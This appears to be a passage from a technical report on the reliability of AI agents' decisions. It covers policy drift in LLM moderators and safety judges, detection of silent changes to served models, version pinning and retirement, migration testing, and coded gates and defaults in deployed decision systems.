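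An agent can also have low drift because it does very little, just as an access controller can prevent leaks by refusing everyone. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 2.9% of runs but completed only 26.9% of its tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57.1% and completed 92.3%. Adding a planning step to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B cut its drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

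For the three models that drifted most, a task that caused drift at least once did so in about 85% of runs on average, so repeating a task would not reliably have avoided drift.

### The same cases under a new policy

Many companies that moderate content with language models put the policy text directly in the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that this lets moderators adapt the model by editing the text instead of retraining it. This works only if the model's decisions follow the text.

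*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested whether rewriting a policy changes how models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Three annotators confirmed that some of the rewrites kept the policy's meaning. Identical reruns at temperature zero changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the sentence structure flipped a further 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the top of the policy flipped a further 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, rewrites flipped no more verdicts than reruns did.

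The researchers then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, and only one of the 516 flips across all five models went from safe to unsafe. The paper concludes that models respond about as strongly to changes in meaning as to changes in wording. Its results contradict this, because for every model the real policy change flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite.

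A model can change its verdicts in the right direction and still apply the new policy incorrectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5%. People had labelled the cases under both strict and lenient standards, and the researchers chose a sample in which the two labels differed for half the cases. If the cases in this test kept that split, a model that agreed with the human labels would have changed about 50% of its verdicts.

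In a more exact test, Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which should change the verdict to safe. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 82% when that model reasoned first, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-supplied policies. In the remaining cases, the models may have judged the content by their own standards, but another rule could sometimes have covered it. Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

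### When the model's prior view wins

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small open models to moderate health claims and possibly hateful posts, first without a policy and then with either a permissive or a strict one. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 10.2% to 80.0%. The researchers interpret unchanged decisions as resistance to the policy.

That interpretation is too broad, because some of those decisions should not have changed. The lowest figure, from Llama-3.1-8B under the strict health policy, covers every claim the model had first allowed, including true claims that the strict policy also allows. The breakdown by content type lets readers examine only the cases where the original decision was wrong under the new policy.

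| Case and required change | Llama-3.1-8B changed | Mistral-7B changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts, remove to allow | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Partly true health claims, remove to allow | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Offensive posts, allow to remove | 87.5% | 100% (13 posts) |
| Partly true health claims, allow to remove | 16.1% | 63.6% |
| False health claims, allow to remove | 17.2% | 82.9% |

Llama followed the new text in most of these cases, but it kept more than 80% of the doubtful health claims that the strict policy required it to remove. It may have misclassified these claims as medically supported, in which case it would allow them under either policy. Removing an offensive post doesn't require medical knowledge, which could explain why Llama followed the strict policy there. Asking the model separately whether each claim is true would distinguish factual mistakes from failures to follow the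 policy.

Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,500 examples lowered the reported rate of change in six of eight conditions. For Llama under the strict hate-speech policy, one of those six, Barreto and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. The training labels marked those posts as allowed, so keeping them was correct.

A training set can also include policy changes. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model whose developers edited rules, for example by adding an exemption, and then relabelled the same content under the edited rules. The model has to use the rule to get both the original and the new label right.

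### Policies with missing details and exceptions

Models also apply their own standards when a policy leaves gaps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky with increasingly detailed versions of its policy. These ranged from 242 words that only defined the labels to about 3,000 words that included the reasons for the rules and their exceptions. Because Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed instructions, the researchers used those of an outside moderation service.

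Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the share that human reviewers flagged. Yet 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same. Both can be true because most posts are harmless. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts without the detailed rules and only 40 of those 80 with them, the number of flags halves but only 4% of decisions change. A team that looked only at the share of unchanged decisions could miss a large effect on the people whose posts it removes.

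The systems also differed in how many violations they missed and how many harmless posts they flagged. Among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 27 broke the rules. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and flagged about 15 harmless posts. GPT-5.6 found about 16 and flagged about 35 harmless posts. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts but found only 12% of the violations.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, had a much lower F1 than the general model it is based on (0.14 against 0.44). Supplying the full policy did not close the gap. This result, like DynaGuard-8B's in the rule-deletion test, suggests that organisations should not assume a specialised safety model will follow their policy more closely than a general one.

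When two models reached different decisions about a post, they usually cited different rules. For posts on the border between rude and acceptable, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 cited the exceptions. The policy contained both passages, so its author would have to state which one takes priority to settle such cases.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much exceptions add to the difficulty. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken. In the simplest policies, each rule stood alone. The next set added exceptions and conditional rules. In one conversation about using location data for research, a conditional rule required written consent, so advice that was otherwise acceptable became a violation. The last set kept this structure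 but expressed it in invented concepts defined in the policy.

GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts. The drop with invented concepts resembles the effect of renaming films and hospitals, since the model can no longer rely on familiar categories. But the model also has to learn new definitions, which itself makes the task harder.

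Requiring an exact list is a demanding standard because the policies average about 21 rules, and one misjudged rule makes the whole list wrong. The score also doesn't distinguish between missing a violation and reporting one that didn't occur.

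## Observing served models: what pinning a version secures

A provider can change the model that makes the decision even when the case, request and policy stay the same. Organisations pin a version to prevent this, but pinning keeps only part of what produces an answer constant.

### What a version name fixes

An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different model at any time. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that always point to the latest stable model. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an agent using that alias changed models twice with no change to its own code.

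A dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identifies one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The provider can still change the software and hardware that run those weights, and the resulting differences in rounding can change outputs. An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weights model controls the software and hardware too.

None of these options keeps the rest of the agent from changing. Its decisions also depend on its tools, the records it retrieves and its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three times in 2025 when modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. Tools can also change quickly. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its ready-made Antigravity agent with renamed tools and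 parameters, and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later.

### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early study that made many users aware that hosted models change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

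Most of GPT-4's 33-point fall in accuracy between March and June came from a change in how it responded to the instruction to think step by step, so it had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. With the instruction, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four, usually just the answer. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives about 50% accuracy when half are prime.

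The programming test had a similar weakness. Code passed only if it ran exactly as the model returned it, so correct code with extra text around it would fail. Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in June. Such mistakes still matter to an organisation whose software expects a bare "approve" or "deny", but it may be able to fix them with a few lines of code instead of changing models.

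The study compared two openly labelled snapshots. A customer who had pinned the March version would have avoided the change for as long as OpenAI served that version. Later researchers tested whether a snapshot itself stays the same.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text a service returns. The auditor sends 25 prompts about ten times each to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then computes

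$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where the first two terms are the average counts within the trusted copy's answers and within the service's answers, and the third is the average count between the two sets. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between sets, *D* is 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and flags the service if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* at least as large.

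In simulations, the test detected alterations such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two.

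A model's text can change without its answers getting worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that models compressed by quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, scored close to the originals on benchmarks. An auditor who checked only total accuracy would miss many cases where the original had been replaced by a quantized version. Individual decisions could still differ, because new errors can offset corrected ones in the total.

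Passing the test does not prove that a model is unaltered either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 failed on mathematics and science questions. But the researchers caution that a pass covers only the prompts tested.

Tests that compare a served model with a trusted copy, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), suit open-weight models. A customer of a closed model has no such copy and can usually only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

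Some services make that comparison easier by returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These can reveal a change too small to alter the chosen token. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" several times, requesting one token each time. Because rounding makes the log-probabilities fluctuate, they average each token's values over the repeats and compare the averages with those from another period.

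The researchers tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. Each comparison used ten responses from each side. The table shows the AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
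| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so the clear advantage of log-probabilities is their lower cost. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original simulations partly because some of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models on outside hosting services. They found none across 19 OpenAI services in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three used earlier for data leaks, the true rate at OpenAI could still be as high as 0.43 changes per service per year. This is encouraging for OpenAI's snapshots, but it covers only models that return log-probabilities.

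Nobody outside the hosting companies knows what the 37 changes were. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software. It also requires log-probabilities, which were available from 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter.

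*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs no log-probabilities. The method looks for prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Near-ties like these make a policy decision fragile at a low temperature, but they are useful for monitoring because even a tiny change to the model visibly shifts how often each token is sampled. A token with a clear lead would be sampled almost every time both before and after the change.

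To find such prompts, the auditor sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce different tokens across the three tries. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested, and monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods. The method probably works poorly on the many recent models that accept only the default temperature.

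A service that diverts only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test with a small Qwen3 model and a version of it compressed to 4 bits. With a prompt that allowed varied answers, the test flagged 42% of the compressed version's answers. By the paper's formula, an auditor would need about 72 requests to catch a service that diverted one in ten. With a prompt that produced less varied answers, the test flagged only 6%, barely more than the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

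All these methods detect changes in a model's responses, but an organisation usually needs to know whether its decisions have changed. A different response to "x" may leave every access decision the same. A team can therefore use a cheap audit to decide when to rerun its own labelled cases.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

A service can also get worse while the model's name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

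- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
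- A compiler bug could remove the most probable token from consideration, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain models.

In December 2024, Anthropic had found a related problem in which its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero (greedy decoding). An agent could therefore return "deny" even when "approve" was far more probable, whereas rounding alone would reverse only close decisions.

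Pinning claude-sonnet-4-20250514 did not protect customers from the routing error, and a small daily test could easily have missed it. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 100 independent test requests would include at least one misrouted request only 55% of the time, and one poor answer looks like ordinary variation. Real requests were not independent, because once one reached the wrong server, its follow-ups usually did too. As a result, some customers got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

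Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic completed the fix on its own platform six weeks after the routing error began. The platform also mattered. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

### How long a pin lasts

A pin works only while the provider serves the version. In November 2026, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November.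 Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also serve Claude, set their own retirement dates.

Some of the models in the experiments described earlier will soon be unavailable. OpenAI plans to shut down two of them on 14 January 2027: GPT-4o-mini, which Shrestha tested on duplicate products, and GPT-4.1-mini, which runs Fadlallah and colleagues' data-quality agent. It announced this on 14 October, only three months ahead, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both.

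Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and an agent's decisions then depend on its fallback. Al Mandalawi and colleagues' access controller runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google shut down in June 2026. The controller denies access when a model call fails, so an unmodified copy would presumably now deny every request. That would block legitimate users, whose complaints would soon reveal the failure.

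A redirected request is harder to notice. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that named the exact version would keep getting answers, but from a different model. Naming an exact version therefore doesn't always pin it, and a team has to check what the provider does when it retires that version.

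A provider can remove a setting while still serving the model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which software calls its models. A team that pinned Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it accepts a temperature must also keep using an older version of the API.

### Testing a replacement

OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a new model on their own work before switching to it. Comparing total accuracy is not enough, because two equally accurate versions can decide individual cases differently. Suppose the old and new versions are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no decisions. They disagree on no cases if they make the same mistakes, on 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) if their mistakes are independent, and on 20% if they never make the same mistake.

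A migration test therefore runs both versions on the same labelled cases and sorts the results into four groups. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 access requests.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% as 50 wrong decisions become correct, but 30 correct ones become wrong. Researchers call these 30 negative flips. Only the 80 changed decisions show which version is better. If the two versions were equally accurate, each change would be as likely to fix an error as to introduce one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 50 would occur about one time in 30.

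The team then has to read the 30 new errors. If 25 of them are approvals of forbidden requests, the new version may be the worse choice despite its higher accuracy. Some flips may also come from ordinary variation between runs, so the team needs to rerun each version to establish a baseline. It also has to test the whole agent, because a coded rule that helps one model can harm another.

Negative flips are common. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every pair. Larger models may do better, and each version had only one attempt at each problem, so some flips may reflect rounding. Sheng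 and Lu mention Cacioli's proposal to measure change with repeated samples instead.

They also tried to predict negative flips without knowing the right answers. The new model's confidence predicted them best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how much the update had changed the answer's token probabilities often helped. No signal worked best for every task and every update.

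With a good signal, an agent could send risky cases back to the old model, as Sheng and Lu showed in a proof of concept. Their signals require access to the models' internal values, and the old version must still be available. An organisation that keeps its own copy of an open model can meet both conditions. A customer of a closed model usually cannot see those values and can use the old version only until the provider retires it.

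### A fixed model in a changing business

Pinning a version keeps the model fixed, but the records, requests and rules continue to change. In the earlier customer-file example, most of the agent's flags were wrong once duplicates had become rare, and pinning would not have prevented this.

A pinned model's knowledge also goes out of date. If the model uses what it learned in training instead of the table's values, as most models did with film directors in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the number of correct new values it could overwrite with old ones grows every month.

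When a policy changes, some of the right answers change too, and the old test results no longer apply. If the team keeps the old labels, an agent that ignores the new rule will score higher than one that follows it. Someone has to relabel the affected cases before the test can measure whether agents follow the new policy.

To distinguish a changed model from a changed business, a team needs a fixed set of cases that it reruns regularly and a fresh sample of recent cases that people have labelled. If accuracy falls on both, the model or its serving software has probably changed. If it falls only on the recent cases, the likely cause is new data, a new mix of cases or a new rule. A monitor that sends "x" every hour can't detect those last three changes.

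### When to keep a version and when to replace it

Pinning a version mainly helps by ruling out a change of model version as the explanation when decisions change. It also lets an organisation rerun an old case if a customer appeals, though the answer may vary between runs. Once the version is retired, the organisation has only its records of what the agent received and returned, unless it runs its own copy of an open model.

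Pinning a version also preserves the model's weaknesses. A customer who pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would have missed its 27-point gain on prime numbers, while one who pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have avoided a 33-point loss. Customers could not have told from the names which update to accept, so the migration test is more useful than a general preference for old or new versions.

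Customers of a hosted snapshot receive fixes to the serving software without a new version, and these fixes can also change the model's answers. Anthropic notes that its fix for the compiler problem may slightly alter which low-probability tokens the model can choose. An organisation that runs its own copy avoids such unannounced changes but has to find and install the fixes itself.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing personal data, it makes sense to pin a version and replace it only after a migration test. The test should start when a suitable successor appears, not when the retirement notice arrives. Sixty days' notice may be enough to run 1,000 cases through two models, but it leaves little time to label them, investigate the new errors and change the prompt or rules.

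## Deployed systems and ablations: what rules add and where they fail

Coded rules can stop a wrong decision whichever model version produced it. The two main ways to combine rules and models are to let the model decide but add hard gates that can overrule it, or to let the rules decide and call the model only when no rule applies. Researchers can test either design by switching one part off and running the same cases again. Most of the systems below have only handled test cases, but a parcel carrier's audit system and a help service for supercomputer users have also handled real ones.

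### Ten gates on a data-access controller

In Al Mandalawi and colleagues' access controller, the model decides first. They tested it on 14 invented requests.

| Right decision | Model alone | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (4 requests) | 4 approved | 4 approved |
| Deny (5 requests) | 2 denied, 3 conditional | 5 denied |
| Conditional (5 requests) | 4 conditional, 1 approved | 4 conditional, 1 approved |

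The gates raised the number of correct decisions from 10 to 13. The model had given conditional approval to a vague request for customer data, a request for profit margins from someone without clearance, and a plan to share data with a third party without an agreement. Each of these errors matches one gate. The researchers applied the gates to the model's existing outputs and do not say whether they wrote the gates before seeing the errors, so the test shows little about requests that nobody anticipated. All five denials were correct, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 57% by the Wilson formula.

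Al Mandalawi and colleagues report that adding the gates reduced the false-approval rate from 3/5 to 0/5. They define a false approval as an outright approval of a request that the controller must deny. Without the gates, the model approved three of those five requests conditionally and none outright, so the rate was already zero by their definition. Granting conditional access to restricted profit margins is still an error. But experts rated all 14 decisions appropriate both with and without the gates, so either they found the three conditional approvals acceptable or their scoring was too lenient to detect the errors.

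The remaining error occurred when the model approved a request to analyse past sales without attaching the required conditions. The gates can only deny requests, so none could have added the missing conditions. According to a table of example cases, later processing corrected this decision to a conditional approval, but the final results still count it as an unconditional approval. The score of 13 out of 14 is correct only if the approval remained unconditional.

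Even at the controller's low temperature, only 13 of the 14 cases received the same decision in all five runs with different seeds. Gates do not guarantee stable decisions, because they test facts the model extracts from the request. If the model finds a purpose in a vague request in one run but not the next, the gate against requests without a purpose fires only in the second run. A gate that looked up clearance in the staff directory would not depend on how the model reads the request.

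The controller denies requests when model calls fail, so it would score perfectly on forbidden requests during an outage. A team therefore has to count these denials separately. Al Mandalawi and colleagues conclude that the controller outperforms its baselines, but they report no results for manual review or a rules-only system.

### Gates that read the database

Gates can also check facts independently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

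The researchers added four gates that compare each proposed change with the current database. They check whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. If a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

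The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a further 750 runs with new seeds, they raised it from 30.8% to 43.1%. Both rounds used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had selected the four gates using the same model. The gain is repeatable on these tasks, but nobody has tested the gates on new ones.

Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 changes and was right every time. Another gate was right about only 5% of the actions it blocked. A team that looked only at the overall success rate would probably have kept both. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions to find the bad gate.

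After a gate blocks a wrong action, the agent still has to find the right one. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two thirds of the runs still failed. With the gates, the success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also rose, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result has not been replicated and the true gain could be close to zero. The gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs, so it too tried to make forbidden changes.

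Extra gates added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools enforce their own rules. An organisation that controls a tool can build the rule into it, as with the data-space connector in the experiments on access requests.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests coded checks with and without a model that judges the conversation. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, coded checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, and adding the model raised it to 72%. Each task was run once, so if the test covered the same 50 tasks, the gain from adding the model is only two tasks.

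When a coded check and a model disagree, the designer has to choose which one prevails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a coded rejection should override a model's approval, but never the reverse. This order suits actions that can do serious harm, but it also lets a coded check that is right 5% of the time overrule the model. Code also can't fix some errors, such as a judge rejecting a correct answer because of its wording.

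### Rules first: the parcel-damage audit

The largest test of rules that decide first comes from a Chinese parcel carrier. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends whether the auditor should approve or reject each appeal against a finding of liability for a damaged parcel.

The program applies about nine groups of rules in a fixed order and stops at the first rule that reaches a decision. The rules use audit records, delivery notes, phone statements and the output of an image detector. For example, if the audit system lists the packaging as damaged but the recipient said it was intact, the program uses the recipient's account. If the packaging is listed as intact and there is no strong evidence for rejection, the program approves the appeal by default.

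The code also contains a model fallback, but the default comes first and applies to every remaining case. According to the system's documentation, the model handled under 1% of cases. Zha and colleagues checked the recorded reasons for each decision and found that the model had handled no cases.

The paper describes the study as a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases, but that total combines three labelled sets, and the first two, with 2,455 cases between them, date from before the 22 days. The developers used the first set to build the rules and kept the second for testing. The third came from a later week in which the appeals had changed, and the developers wrote some of the newest rules in response to it. The labels are auditors' final decisions, which may lean towards the system's answer because auditors see it before they decide.

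The table compares the rules with two alternatives, one that approves every appeal and one that sends cases to Claude Opus 4.6 instead of approving them by default.

| | Training set (993) | Held-out set (1,462) | Drifted set (894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Rules only | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Rules with model fallback | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to the model | 13.3% | 15.6% | 19.7% |

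On the training set, the rules beat automatic approval by 5.0 percentage points. On the held-out set the advantage was only 0.7 points, or about 10 cases, which could be due to chance. With the fallback on, the system did worse than automatic approval on both the held-out and drifted sets.

Accuracy understates what the rules contribute, because a system that approved every appeal would catch no unjustified ones. The rules caught 39% of the appeals that auditors rejected in the training set, 29% in the held-out set and 34% in the drifted set. But only 53% of the system's rejections in the held-out set were correct.

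### What the model fallback changed

The model affects overall accuracy only through the cases it receives. If *s* is the share of cases sent to the model, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = s \times (\text{model's accuracy} - \text{default's accuracy})$$

where both accuracies refer to those cases alone. On the drifted set, a loss of 4.3 points from 19.7% of cases means that the model was about 22 points less accurate there than automatic approval. The corresponding gap was 8 points on the training set and 19 on the held-out set. So the loss grew under drift for two reasons: more cases reached the model, and it did worse on them.

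A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a fallback. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) derives a similar formula and tests systems in which a cheaper model decides first. When the fallback was the best language model available, the combined system's accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below to 1.3 points above that of the language model alone.

Zha and colleagues attribute the whole loss to false rejections, appeals the model rejected but auditors approved. Their figures for the drifted set seem to contradict this. A loss of 4.3 points among 894 cases means about 38 more errors, but false rejections rose by only 10, from 86 to 96. The other 28 errors cannot be false approvals, because the model received only cases that the rules would have approved anyway.

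The published counts of false rejections are probably misprinted. In the held-out set, auditors rejected about 342 appeals. The rules caught 29% of these, or about 99, which made up 53% of the system's rejections, so about 88 rejections were wrong. The published figure is 59. The same calculation for the drifted set gives about 55, but the published figure is 86. If Zha and colleagues swapped the two numbers, false rejections on the drifted set rose from 59 to 96. That increase of 37 accounts for nearly all of the additional errors, and their explanation holds.

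The model rejected too many appeals. When it judged the training set without rules, its scores imply that it rejected more than half the cases, whereas auditors rejected about a quarter. Its accuracy was 43.8%. Stating the usual approval rate in the prompt might have reduced this bias, and would be easy to try before discarding the fallback.

A comment in the program's code recommends rejecting doubtful appeals, because staff can reconsider a rejection but cannot undo an approval. With the swapped figures corrected, the fallback added 54 false rejections on the held-out set and caught about 12 more unjustified appeals. That trade is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. On the drifted set, the fallback caught almost no additional unjustified appeals, so no such difference in harm would justify it.

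A network setting nearly led the researchers to the opposite conclusion. In the first attempt, it made every call to the model fail, and the program approved those appeals by default. Accuracy on the training set barely changed, so the fallback looked harmless. The researchers found the problem by reading the recorded reasons. An organisation could have the same fault for months while believing that a model was checking its difficult cases.

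### Where the coded rules fell behind

The coded rules did worse on another set of 139 cases from the same company. They scored 74.1%, below the 77.0% from approving every appeal, while Claude Opus 4.6 without rules scored 82.7%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the coded rules is wide, from 66.9% to 81.3%.

The 139 cases had a different mix of disputes from the training set, with complaints about insufficient cushioning making up 10.8% of them rather than 1.6%. But most errors came from a rule missing from the program, which was to reject an appeal if an earlier audit had settled the question and the appellant offered no new evidence. The program wrongly approved 23 appeals, and a model given versions of the policy in ordinary language, which included this rule, caught 22 of them. Nobody had put the rule into the program because it would have improved accuracy on the training set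 by less than two points, though it would have added about six points on the 139 cases.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% here without rules but only 43.8% on the training set. A gap that large suggests that the prompt or the information in each case changed along with the cases, so the two results do not show how one fixed system responds to new cases.

Rules can also worsen the decisions of a model that reads them. Zha and colleagues gave six models an uncorrected first draft of the policy, which a language model had written from records of auditors' work. The table shows the models' accuracy on the 139 cases.

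| Model | Change with first-draft rules (points) | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.6 | 82.7% | 74.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.2 | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | −3.6 | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +0.7 | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5 | +3.8 | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +22.8 | 50.4% | 73.2% |

The researchers suggest that strong models follow a poor written rule even when their own judgement would have been better. GLM-5 does not fit this pattern, since without rules it was nearly as accurate as Opus, yet it improved with them. Kimi's large gain may come mainly from approving more often, since even with the rules it did worse than automatic approval.

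One written rule rejected any appeal whose record showed a code for shared liability. It failed because the audit system displays the current code, which a reviewer might have assigned while granting the appeal. In the round of testing that exposed the problem, the policy's accuracy fell to 70%, with six errors in 20 cases, from 90% in the previous round. The corrected rule uses the words reviewers write to describe what they did, so some of the policy's accuracy may come from information about decisions that reviewers had already made.

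Staff later replaced the 62 written rules with a four-rule decision tree, without first checking it on old cases. Average accuracy across five models fell from 78.9% to 66.8% on the validation cases. The old rules had an advantage there because the team had refined them on those cases, but the new rules also scored lower on 40 held-out cases (67.5% versus 75.1%). A rule change needs the same paired test as a change of model version.

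### Choosing what happens when nothing decides

Every system needs a default for cases in which no rule applies or a component fails. Suppose that a share *q* of the cases reaching the default should be denied, a wrong approval costs *A*, and a wrong denial costs *D*. Approving them all costs *qA* per case on average, and denying them all costs (1 − *q*)*D*. Denial is therefore the cheaper default when

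$$\frac{A}{D} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If a quarter of these cases should be denied, as in the parcel audit overall, denial does less harm on average when a wrong approval is more than three times as harmful as a wrong denial. If a data leak is 100 times as harmful as a delay, denial does less harm on average even when only one request in a hundred is forbidden. This supports denying by default in access control. A carrier with many small, mostly justified appeals may reasonably approve by default.

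The right default can change even if no one edits a rule. If the share of unjustified appeals rose from 25% to 40%, the threshold would fall from 3 to 1.5. The parcel study does not test this kind of shift, because auditors rejected between 23% and 26% of appeals in all three large sets, including the drifted one.

A system needs a default for when a gate fails. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the system allows the change to the booking, so a bug in the gate doesn't block customers. But if a new kind of reservation lacks a field and this crashes the cancellation gate, the airline loses the gate's protection for those reservations. For important prohibitions, it is safer to block the action and alert someone.

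### Copying facts with code

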